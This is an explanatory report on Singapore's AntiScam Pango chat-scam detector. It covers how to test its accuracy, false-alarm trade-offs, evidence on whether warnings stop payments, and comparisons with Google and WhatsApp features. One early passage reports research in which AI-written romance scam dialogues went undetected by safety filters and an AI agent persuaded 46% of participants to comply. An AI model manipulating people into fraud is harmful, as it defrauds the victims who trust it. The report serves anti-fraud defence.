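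In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025), Shen, Yan, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge phone calls while the caller was still talking, and examined the trade-off between catching more scams and warning early. A chat detector faces the same trade-off, though it usually has more time because days can pass between messages.

The most worrying result is that popular safety filters detected none of the AI-written romance scam dialogues that researchers ran through them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan, Rozenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studied scams in which the fraudster builds a romantic relationship by text over weeks and then proposes a fake investment. In a week-long experiment, 46% of the participants who chatted with an AI agent complied with its request, compared with 18% of those who chatted with a human operator.

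Those filters are general tools for harmful content, and nobody had fine-tuned them on scam reports, so Pango should do better than zero. The result still shows how little there is to detect in the trust-building stage. A friendly chat about work and family contains no harmful sentences, even when a scammer is writing. The detector has its best chance when the scammer brings up money, but by then the victim may trust the scammer more than the app.

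None of these studies tested a fine-tuned, phone-sized detector on private chats that last for days. *Bastion*, the independent project based on Gemma 4 E2B, is more like Pango's model, but its 100 test samples are too few to measure its false alarm rate. If half of them were harmless and the model flagged none of those, the rate could still be as high as 6%.

### Scams that differ from the training examples

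Scammers reuse scripts, so a collection of scam reports contains many near-copies. If the developers choose the test examples at random, the model will have seen near-copies of many of them during training and will score higher than it would on new scams. A fairer method is to train on reports from before a certain date and test on scams that first appeared afterwards.

Scam reports are also an unrepresentative sample, because victims who still believe the scammer don't file them. Those victims' conversations may be the hardest to recognise as scams.

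Scammers can also use AI to easily produce many versions of the same message. Suppose a detector has an 89% chance of flagging each version, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. The real chance is probably lower, because versions of the same scam resemble each other. But a test with only one version of each scam would overestimate how well the detector works against someone who keeps trying.

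GovTech warns in its help answers for AntiScam Pango that the AI "will sometimes get it wrong in both directions". The continuous training that Siew reported is still only a plan.

### Choosing between missed scams and false alarms

The developers can reduce false warnings, which erode trust, by letting more scams through, and vice versa. In the interview with Jian Ming, GovTech described balancing the two as the hardest part of the team's anti-scam work, and said the balance needs constant adjustment as scammers change tactics.

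For scam websites, the team can leave doubtful cases to human analysts. Pango can't send private chats to analysts without breaking its privacy promise. It can only show a warning or not, and the user has to judge the doubtful cases.

Two invented settings show what is at stake in the same million conversations:

| Setting | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
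| Cautious | 80% | 0.05% | 800 | about 500 |
| Sensitive | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 |

The sensitive setting catches 150 more scams but gives about 9,500 more false warnings, or 63 for each additional scam. If a false warning takes up ten seconds of someone's time, 63 of them take up about ten minutes. Spending that time to catch one more scam seems worthwhile when the median loss in a reported scam is S$1,350.

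With the sensitive setting, users would see more than ten false warnings for every true one. These would waste their time, but the bigger problem is that many users would stop reading the warnings. The extra 150 warnings would then help fewer people, and so might the other 800. The cautious setting is probably the better default for an app that people install voluntarily and can delete in seconds. People who know they are at higher risk could choose the sensitive one.

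### What a convincing field test would publish

The beta alone will not show how accurate the app is or how many of its warnings are false. When Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, announced the app, she invited the public to try it and give feedback, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Feedback helps find false alarms because users notice them, but users don't notice a missed scam until they have lost money, if at all.

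GovTech also receives little data from the phones. It could perhaps count the warnings shown to users who have turned on AntiScam Pango's optional analytics, but without the messages or the safe senders lists, it couldn't tell how many were correct.

A proper trial would need volunteers who agree to extra questions and tests. After each warning, the app could ask them whether the conversation was harmless, then ask again a month later, when some victims who first said yes will have realised it was a scam. The app could send GovTech only the answers and leave the messages on the phone. The police could help find missed scams by asking people who report a scam whether they had Pango installed and whether it warned them. Researchers could also send realistic test scams to volunteers who had consented to receive them.

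The trial would have to be large. If one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, 5,000 volunteers having 20 chats each a month would encounter about 100 scams in that time. If Pango caught 89 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 94%. If it caught 890 of 1,000, the range would narrow to 87% to 91%. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 0.1%, the developers would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false warnings. To show with the same confidence that it was below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000.

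The published results should include:

- the number of scams and harmless conversations, where they came from, and how the testers decided which was which
- the detection rate for each main type of scam, with separate figures for English and other languages
- the share of scams that the app flagged before the victim sent money or a password
- the false alarm rate per conversation, the number of false warnings per user per month, and the precision in ordinary use
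- separate counts of scams that the filter missed, that Gemma missed and that never reached the app
- results for saved contacts, unknown senders and group chats
- results on scams that appeared after the training ended, and on reworded and AI-written versions
- all of these figures for both Standard and Enhanced Protection, measured on the phones and the app version that people actually use, ideally by testers from outside GovTech and Google.

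## Does a warning stop people from paying?

Warnings have stopped many people from paying a fraudster in experiments with simulated payments, especially when the same screen offered an easy way to cancel. Nobody has published such a test of Pango's alerts, and an experiment can't recreate the trust a victim has built up in a scammer over weeks.

### From installing the app to keeping the money

A correct alert saves money only if the person has installed Pango, has left its permissions on, notices the alert before paying, believes it and decides not to pay. The table starts with 1,000 people whom scammers approach on a service that Pango covers. All the percentages are invented.

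| Step | Share who get this far from the step before | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Has Pango, with permissions on | 10% | 100 |
| Pango detects the scam | 68% | 68 |
| Notices the alert in time | 80% | 54 |
| Believes it | 60% | 33 |
| Stops | 80% | 26 |

With these figures, a perfect detector would raise the last number from 26 to 38, while doubling the users would raise it to 52. Even 10% may be too high. *ScamShield*, a quarterly report from Open Government Products (OGP), puts the app's "monthly defended users" at about 196,000 in the third quarter of 2026, not counting iPhones on which it works passively. That is roughly 3% of Singapore's population, and GovTech recommends ScamShield to far more people than it does Pango.

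Some of the 26 would have backed out without an alert, so a trial needs a comparison group that gets none. It also needs a scam that fools some people in that group. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated scam calls to 72 people, half of them legally blind. Some heard no warning, and others heard a short spoken one or a longer one that described the scam. Only two people pressed the key that the caller asked for, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Nobody in the group without a warning fell for the scam either, so the calls can't show whether people heed the warnings, as the title says.

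### Why a victim may dismiss a correct alert

By Friday, the applicant has spent four days talking to the recruiter and believes she has a job. To heed Pango's alert, she would have to give that up and trust an app that she knows makes mistakes.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a British report on scams in which victims send the money themselves, notes that some people are already psychologically committed by the time they pay and want to get it over with. It lists four weaknesses that fraudsters exploit, all of which the recruiter can use: people judge an offer less critically when they badly need something, they trust familiar names, they take convincing detail as proof, and they make worse decisions in a hurry.

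*Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the clearest trigger of payment. The time and effort victims had already invested kept them talking to the scammer but had less to do with their decision to pay. The study relies on people's own accounts, so it can't prove that time pressure caused the payments. It still suggests that an alert should mention the scammer's deadline and tell the applicant that she can wait until tomorrow.

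Scammers can also counter a warning. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from South Korea, describes how a fake prosecutor might respond to an alert with legal threats and forged court documents. If the recruiter has already told the applicant to expect false alarms, Friday's alert will seem to confirm what the recruiter said.

### ScamShield's trend alerts

OGP tried another kind of warning in 2026. ScamShield's *What are Scam Trend Alerts?* describes a trial feature for a small group of users. Those who opted in received at most one notification a week, based on police advisories, about scams then circulating in Singapore.

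OGP sent eight weekly alerts and surveyed 1,006 users. Of the respondents who had read an alert, 97% found it useful. But only 13.3% of eligible users opted in, and the average open rate was about 16%, so roughly 2 in every 100 eligible users opened each alert. OGP could not establish that the alerts led to more checks, reports or protection on the phone. It removed the feature on 7 September to concentrate on protection it could measure, and may try again when it has better tools for measuring behaviour.

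People can find a warning useful without doing anything differently, so GovTech should not judge Pango by a satisfaction survey. Users also drop out at each optional step, and Pango requires more of people than the trend alerts did, since they have to install a separate app and let it read their notifications.

The 16% open rate for trend alerts is not a good estimate of how many people will read Pango's alerts. A trend alert was general news about a scam the reader might never encounter, and ignoring it usually did no harm. Pango's alert is about a conversation happening on the user's own phone, so people should be much more likely to read it. They may also find it harder to accept, because believing it would mean suspecting someone they know.

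General warnings have had disappointing results elsewhere too. Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, found no significant effect on fraud from a mass message that a large Danish bank sent to customers over 40. In an Australian government trial, BETA's *On the alert*, adding icons to cybersecurity emails raised the share that people opened, but opening an email doesn't mean someone will refuse to pay a scammer.

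### An easy way out

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on payment warnings. In a simulated banking app, 8,958 British adults each handled three payments: a kitchen bill, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and a tax demand. One of the three was fraudulent, and participants had an incentive to avoid it and make the other two.

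The comparison group saw warnings like those banks already used. Other groups got prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. In some versions, warnings appeared mainly when a payment looked risky.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bank warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings and buttons | about 10% | about 43% |
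| Targeted warnings | no significant change | about 65% |
| Targeted warnings and buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made the biggest difference. Targeted warnings without them did not significantly reduce fraud, although people completed more genuine payments when they saw fewer warnings. Messages about the money people could lose cut fraudulent payments by 18%, or about four percentage points, but had no effect on the tax scam. The researchers suggest that people feared legal trouble more than losing money.

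Repetition weakened the messages about losses, which no longer had a significant effect when the fraud came third, after participants had seen them on two earlier payments. The buttons worked at least as well then as when the fraud came earlier. With targeted warnings and buttons, only 1% of participants paid the fraudster when the fraud came last.

Akesson and colleagues also made some of the targeted warnings less accurate, so that they appeared on genuine payments too. This did not make people significantly more likely to pay the fraudster. The result is mildly reassuring for Pango, but three payments in one sitting are too few to show what happens after months of false alerts. The Payment Systems Regulator report warns that too many prompts cause "cognitive fatigue and muscle memory effects", meaning people get tired of warnings and dismiss them automatically. It recommends fewer, better-targeted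 prompts. The University of Nottingham's *Why we fall for scams* (2025) names John Gathergood, one of the experiment's three researchers, as the report's author, so the report is not independent support for the experiment.

A false alert probably damages trust more when it concerns a relative than when it concerns a stranger. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested another AI detector, which wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations, all of them with people who had texted a wrong number. Most users would forgive mistakes like these about strangers.

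Pango cannot add a cancel button to a bank's app, but its own alert could include one button that calls the ScamShield helpline and another that sets a reminder to reconsider in an hour. When the sender has just asked for money, both buttons should be easier to reach than "Mark as Safe".

### Before the scam, during the chat or at the payment

Warning people while they were looking at risky offers worked better than advising them beforehand in an experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian financial regulator. More than 2,000 people divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investments on a simulated social media site. According to the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, general advice before they started reduced the money they put into AI-enhanced scams by 10%, while a simulated browser tool that flagged risky offers on the page reduced it by 31%.

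Pango's alert resembles the browser tool because it appears where the deception happens. The Payment Systems Regulator report mentions messaging apps as one place for such "just-in-time" warnings, before the victim reaches the bank. But participants in the Canadian trial lost no money of their own by ignoring the tool, and no scammer was there to persuade them to ignore it. With the tool, participants still put in more than two-thirds of the money that would have gone into the scams without it.

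The Korean study tested whether several warnings work better than one. Kim and colleagues played 98 people a simulated call from a fake prosecutor and had them rate their suspicion at five stages. One group got no warning, and another got a single alert when the caller asked for financial information. For the third group, an AI model predicted at each stage what the caller would say next.

Suspicion fell before the caller asked about money, then rose sharply when he did. At that stage it averaged 6.27 in the group with predictions, 6.00 in the group with one alert and 5.23 in the group with none. At the final stage, the scores were 5.73, 5.63 and 4.43. The researchers concluded that a single alert has only a temporary effect, because the single-alert group did not differ significantly from the group without warnings across the whole call. But after the alert, that group's scores were almost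 as high as those of the group with continuous predictions. The study had about 33 people in each group, too few to settle whether Pango should warn once or repeatedly. It also measured suspicion, not payment, and participants knew from the start that the caller might be a fraud.

Predicting the scammer's next move is still promising for Pango. If the applicant got an alert on Thursday that the recruiter would probably ask for a fee next, the recruiter's message on Friday would confirm the prediction.

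Such an early alert is possible with a large model. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* tested its detector on 83 scam conversations with a median length of 469 turns. The detector caught all of them, half by the sixth turn. The collection contained no harmless chats, so the test didn't measure how many false alarms such early alerts would cause. The detector also used a model with 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the average detection came at turn 15 instead of turn 9. Pango's much smaller model may need even more turns.

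There is little evidence on whether an alert should explain the particular scam or just look alarming. Gulesci (2024) registered a trial that would help answer this, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*. Gulesci planned to split 3,000 people equally into four groups, which would get general tips, tips about the specific fraud, a visual warning or no warning before confirming a payment. The registry entry contains no results.

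### Warnings on real payments

National Australia Bank (NAB) shows customers alerts as they make payments. In November and December 2024, customers abandoned payments worth A$48.5 million after an alert, according to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025). NAB (2025) later put the number of alerts at almost one million.

The figures are valuable because they come from real customers using their own money. They show that alerts can interrupt payments on a large scale, but not how much money the alerts saved. Some of the abandoned payments were probably legitimate, and some customers may have paid the scammer later or through another bank. NAB had no comparison group of customers who made similar payments without alerts.

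### Scam Vaccine: practising beforehand

OGP is also trying to prepare people before they meet a scammer. It opened sign-ups for Scam Vaccine on 20 September 2026, and more than 700 people had registered by 2 October (Koh, 2026, *'Scam vaccines' built by GovTech unit aims to help Singapore residents*). Volunteers receive simulated scams by phone call or WhatsApp without advance notice. OGP picks new scams from reports to ScamShield, and an AI model plays the scammer and responds to what the volunteer says. Volunteers cannot lose money, and the system ends the exercise if it detects high stress. Afterwards, volunteers receive a report on the warning signs they caught and those they should watch for.

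Singapore had already tried a simpler version, the first National Simulated Scams Exercise. From March to August 2026, volunteers could receive automated calls from fake government officials, according to Mothership's *S'pore to hold scam exercise where people get calls simulating scammers* (2026).

Neither programme has published results on behaviour, but a trial has tested a similar approach. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to three groups. One spent about 15 minutes on a game that simulated scams and explained the scammers' tricks, another watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and the third played an unrelated game. The scam game made people better at recognising scams than the videos and tips did, and the improvement was still there 21 days later. Its players also became more suspicious of genuine offers at first, but this wore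 off. The trial tested people on ten invented scenarios and did not measure whether they lost less money.

Two Singapore residents raised sensible doubts with Koh. Louis Sim, a marketing director, wondered whether practice could make people overconfident about unfamiliar scams. Agnes Tan, a civil servant, worried that her 80-year-old mother might mistake a real scam for a drill. Tay Paul Hong, OGP's lead product manager, said the team was working to measure whether the programme changes behaviour.

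Scam Vaccine could also help test Pango, since both come from GovTech. The agency could give Pango to a random half of the volunteers with suitable phones, send all of them simulated WhatsApp scams, and count how many in each half agreed to pay. Volunteers who expect a drill will be more suspicious than real victims, so the simulations would have to fool a fair number of those without the app.

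## How does it differ from the scam warnings of Google and WhatsApp?

Google and WhatsApp also have AI scam warnings. One of Google's works much like Pango, reading chat notifications on Pixel phones, and has been available in Singapore since September 2026. Pango's advantages are that it is trained on local scam reports, covers Telegram, and checks saved contacts, whom Google Messages and WhatsApp skip.

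### Google Messages

Google Messages is an Android texting app that handles SMS, MMS (texts with pictures) and RCS, a newer standard that works over the internet. Google added Scam Detection in March 2025. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, AI on the phone looks for suspicious patterns in conversations with people outside the user's contacts. If it finds one, it warns the user, who can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. The feature is on by default and launched in English in the US, the UK and Canada. Google promised to add more countries.

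With Google's scam warnings, messages leave the phone only if the user reports a conversation. Google and the phone companies then receive the sender's details and recent messages from the chat. A Pango report contains only one message, so Google's reviewers have a better chance of recognising a scam that develops over many messages.

On 14 October 2026, the day of the DeepMind post, Google announced Enhanced protection, a stronger, optional setting that uses larger Gemini models in the cloud for chats with unknown senders. It is unrelated to Pango's mode of the same name. According to *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026), the processing runs in Private AI Compute, a sealed-off system that Google says even its own staff cannot see into.

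Google's example shows why it wants the larger models. InternetUA's *Gemini тепер розпізнаватиме шахрайські повідомлення на Android* (2026) describes a stranger who sends a photo with a dog. The recipient replies that it is the wrong number, but the stranger keeps chatting and asks for a name. Nobody has mentioned money, so a small model on a phone would probably find little to flag. The earlier warning requires sending private text to a server, which GovTech and DeepMind set out to avoid.

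The setting also checks links on the phone with Gemini Nano, a small version of Gemini. *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026) reports that this can catch new websites that no list includes yet. It needs a recent phone, such as a Pixel 10 or a Samsung Galaxy S26.

### Google's warnings in chat notifications

Google's closest equivalent to Pango launched in the US in November 2025, on the Pixel 6 and newer phones. Android Authority's *Pixel phones are now snitching on scammers in your chat apps* (2025) lists WhatsApp, Signal and Twitter among the apps the feature covers. A suspicious notification gets a red icon and a "Likely scam" button that opens an explanation.

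The feature is on by default. According to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*, the feature analyses new notifications in an isolated environment and sends a message to Google only if the user chooses to share it. Like Pango, it does not warn about messages that arrive while the user has the chat open.

Google has a partial workaround for that problem in the US. Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026) reports that Google's keyboard can show a warning when the user starts replying to a suspicious message in certain apps. The job applicant might see such a warning on Friday evening, when she already has the recruiter's chat open.

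Blake (2026) reported in *Google's September Pixel Drop Brings Scam Alerts to Canada* on 15 September that the notification warnings were coming to Singapore and eight other countries, with support for more languages. GovTech presented Pango's beta seven weeks later.

Simons lists Honor, Infinix, Motorola, OnePlus, OPPO, Tecno, vivo and Xiaomi as the next brands to get Google's warnings, and InternetUA adds realme. Neither mentions Samsung. Simons wrote as if the warnings were arriving immediately, but Pogorelec reported that Google was still working with the manufacturers and aimed for later in 2026. On 2 December, *Google is cracking down on AI scams with its latest Android security* (Wood, 2026) reported another Android upgrade against scams, so Google's side of this comparison may soon be out of date.

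### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

Meta (2026), which owns WhatsApp, published a technical description of Scam Alert on 12 August. A user who switches it on downloads a small model, which Meta trained on patterns in scam conversations that users had reported. The model checks incoming messages from people outside the user's contacts. If it detects a possible scam, a warning visible only to the recipient appears in the chat. The user can block or report the sender, continue the chat, or mark it as trusted.

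By late August, some testers of WhatsApp's Android beta could use Scam Alert, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026). Meta has not announced a date or a list of countries for the full release.

Meta's Scam Alert is much easier for outsiders to check than Pango. Meta publishes the model's weights so that researchers can test whether it detects anything besides scams. Before releasing a version, Meta also records its digital fingerprint in a public log that nobody can edit, and the phone rejects any model whose fingerprint is not in the log. This makes it very hard to send one person a model that detects something else. GovTech could adopt the same measures.

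WhatsApp sends Meta some statistics about its warnings. Each phone records how many warnings it showed and how the user responded. Sealed-off computers combine the counts from many phones and add random noise, so Meta sees only approximate totals. Meta wants to use these totals to estimate false alarms, but they will be an imperfect guide because a victim who believes the scammer also presses "trust". GovTech may learn even less, since Pango's analytics are off by default.

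### The products side by side

| | Pango | Google Messages | Google Messages with Enhanced protection | Pixel chat notifications | WhatsApp Scam Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps covered | SMS, WhatsApp, Telegram | Google Messages | Google Messages | Several, including WhatsApp and Signal | WhatsApp |
| Access to text | Notifications | Inside the app | Inside the app | Notifications | Inside the app |
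| Saved contacts | Checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not stated | Not checked |
| Model | Gemma, on the phone | Unnamed, on the phone | Gemini in the cloud, Gemini Nano on the phone for links | Unnamed, on the phone | Small model, on the phone |
| Languages | Mainly English | English at launch | Not stated | English at first, more since September 2026 | Not stated |
| Phones and countries | Android 12 and 6 GB of memory, made for Singapore | Android, at first in the US, UK and Canada | Android, countries not stated, recent phones for link checks | Pixel 6 and newer in the US, Singapore and other countries | Some Android beta testers |
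| Default | Separate installation | On | Off | On | Off |
| What leaves the phone | Reports, optional analytics, possibly technical data | Reports | Reports, and messages for cloud analysis | Messages the user shares | Reports, messages the user shares, anonymous counts |
| Published accuracy | 89%, second-hand and unexplained | None | None | None | None |

Given the last row, it is impossible to say which product catches the most scams. Post Today is the only source for Pango's 89%. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* cites a survey, commissioned by Google, in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. The survey measures what people remember receiving, not how many scams the AI detects, and scammers may target the two groups at different rates.

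### Is Pango the only one that follows a conversation?

Like Google's tools, Pango analyses a conversation instead of single messages. Reports on Pango emphasise this feature, which is an advantage over ScamShield's number lists. Google used the term "conversational scams" in March 2025, 19 months before the DeepMind post, and promised warnings "over the course of a conversation". Meta likewise says its model uses "conversational structure" as well as language.

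Pango could still follow conversations better, because its second stage reads a wider set of messages. Google describes the Pixel feature only as analysing new notifications, and its example is a request for personal information, which a single message can contain. If the Pixel feature reads only the current notification, Pango has an advantage. None of the companies has disclosed how many earlier messages its model reads.

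Outsiders could test whether the detector uses earlier messages by sending the fake recruiter's whole five-day chat to one phone and only Friday's request for S$80 to an identical phone. A warning on only the first phone would mean the detector had used the earlier messages. The tester would need to repeat this with many scripts, and nobody has published such a comparison.

Saved contacts probably matter more in practice. The applicant may well save the recruiter's number on Tuesday, when the recruiter seems to be offering a job. Google Messages and WhatsApp would then stop checking the recruiter's messages because he is no longer an unknown sender, but Pango would still check them.

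### A government app or a built-in tool

GovTech's access to Singapore's scam reports is the best argument for a government app, since a global company has less reason to train a model on local details. GovTech can also work across competing companies' apps. Before the Pixel feature launched, Android Authority found a list of apps in Google's software that did not include Telegram, where about 3,500 of Singapore's scam cases began in 2025. The list was not final, so Google may have added Telegram since.

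WhatsApp has better access to its own chats than Pango does. Its Scam Alert runs inside the app, so it should be able to check messages in muted and open chats that never produce a notification. Google controls Android, so it can also act on phone calls, which Pango does not do. Pogorelec describes a feature that checks with a participating bank's app whether the bank really made an incoming call, and ends the call if it did not. According to InternetUA, this has blocked more than three million fake calls in Brazil since June.

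The built-in tools also have an advantage in reach, though WhatsApp's is smaller than Google's. A feature that is on by default can help people who never think about scams. Scam Alert is off by default, and the low take-up of ScamShield's trend alerts suggests that few people will switch it on. Pango requires even more effort from users.

A Pixel owner in Singapore who uses only WhatsApp and rarely saves new numbers may gain little from Pango except its local training. Pango is more useful to a Samsung owner who uses Telegram. Running both detectors could catch more scams, but the user would also see the false alarms from both.

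GovTech could also give Google anonymised local examples for its built-in warnings, which would protect people who never install Pango. Neither has announced such a plan.

### Criticism of the built-in tools

Notebookcheck's *WhatsApp Scam Alert* objected in August that the feature ignores saved contacts, where it said the most dangerous scams occur. A scammer who takes over a friend's account can message the victim without triggering a warning, but such takeovers made up only 2.3% of Singapore's reported scams in the first half of 2026. Scammers whom the victim has saved as contacts are probably the bigger problem. Meta has not explained the restriction, but it may want to avoid false alarms about friends, which are especially annoying.

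Notebookcheck also criticised the option to trust a chat, because a victim under pressure may press it and never see another warning. Pango's "Mark as Safe" has the same weakness. Google handles this better on Pixel phones, where "Not a scam" pauses detection for that conversation "for a while". GovTech should copy this. Meta does not appear to have answered either criticism directly, but it describes user control as a design principle and says it will keep improving the feature during the beta.

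In Commsrisk's *Android Adds AI Scam Warnings for Voice and Messages*, Eric Priezkalns argued in March 2025 that Google's English-only launch left out many likely victims, and that a high success rate on a narrow range of English scams would prove little. He also expected false alarms, noting that Gmail had filed messages from one of his own accounts as junk. The Android detector also becomes useless once a scammer persuades the victim to move to an app it cannot monitor.

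Google is not known to have replied directly. It has since added languages and countries, and the notification warnings cover several apps, which addresses part of the criticism. Google also tells users that the feature may not catch every scam.

All these points apply to Pango too. It mainly recognises English, and a scammer can move the victim to Signal, which Pango does not check. Even a move from SMS to WhatsApp might help the scammer, because GovTech does not say whether the app connects messages from the same person across services. If it doesn't, Gemma would assess the WhatsApp chat without the earlier texts.

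### Moving Pango's features into ScamShield

GovTech has not committed to moving Pango's features into ScamShield. The help page for AntiScam Pango says only that GovTech "may explore" this, and Wong likewise reported that the agency would explore integration.

A merger with ScamShield would solve Pango's biggest problem, which is persuading people to install a second anti-scam app. But many ScamShield users may have phones with less than the 6 GB of memory Pango needs, so GovTech would have to offer chat scanning only on newer phones or build a smaller model.

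The two apps also have different privacy rules, since Pango reads ongoing chats and messages from saved contacts, which ScamShield's SMS filter skips. If GovTech combines them, chat scanning should have its own switch and be off by default, so people who only want to block scam calls don't have to let the app read their chats.

On iPhones, a merger would not bring automatic warnings, because iOS does not let ScamShield read notifications either. GovTech could still let users paste a suspicious chat into ScamShield and have a model on the phone assess it. That would help only people who already have doubts, but they could check a whole conversation without sending it to anyone.
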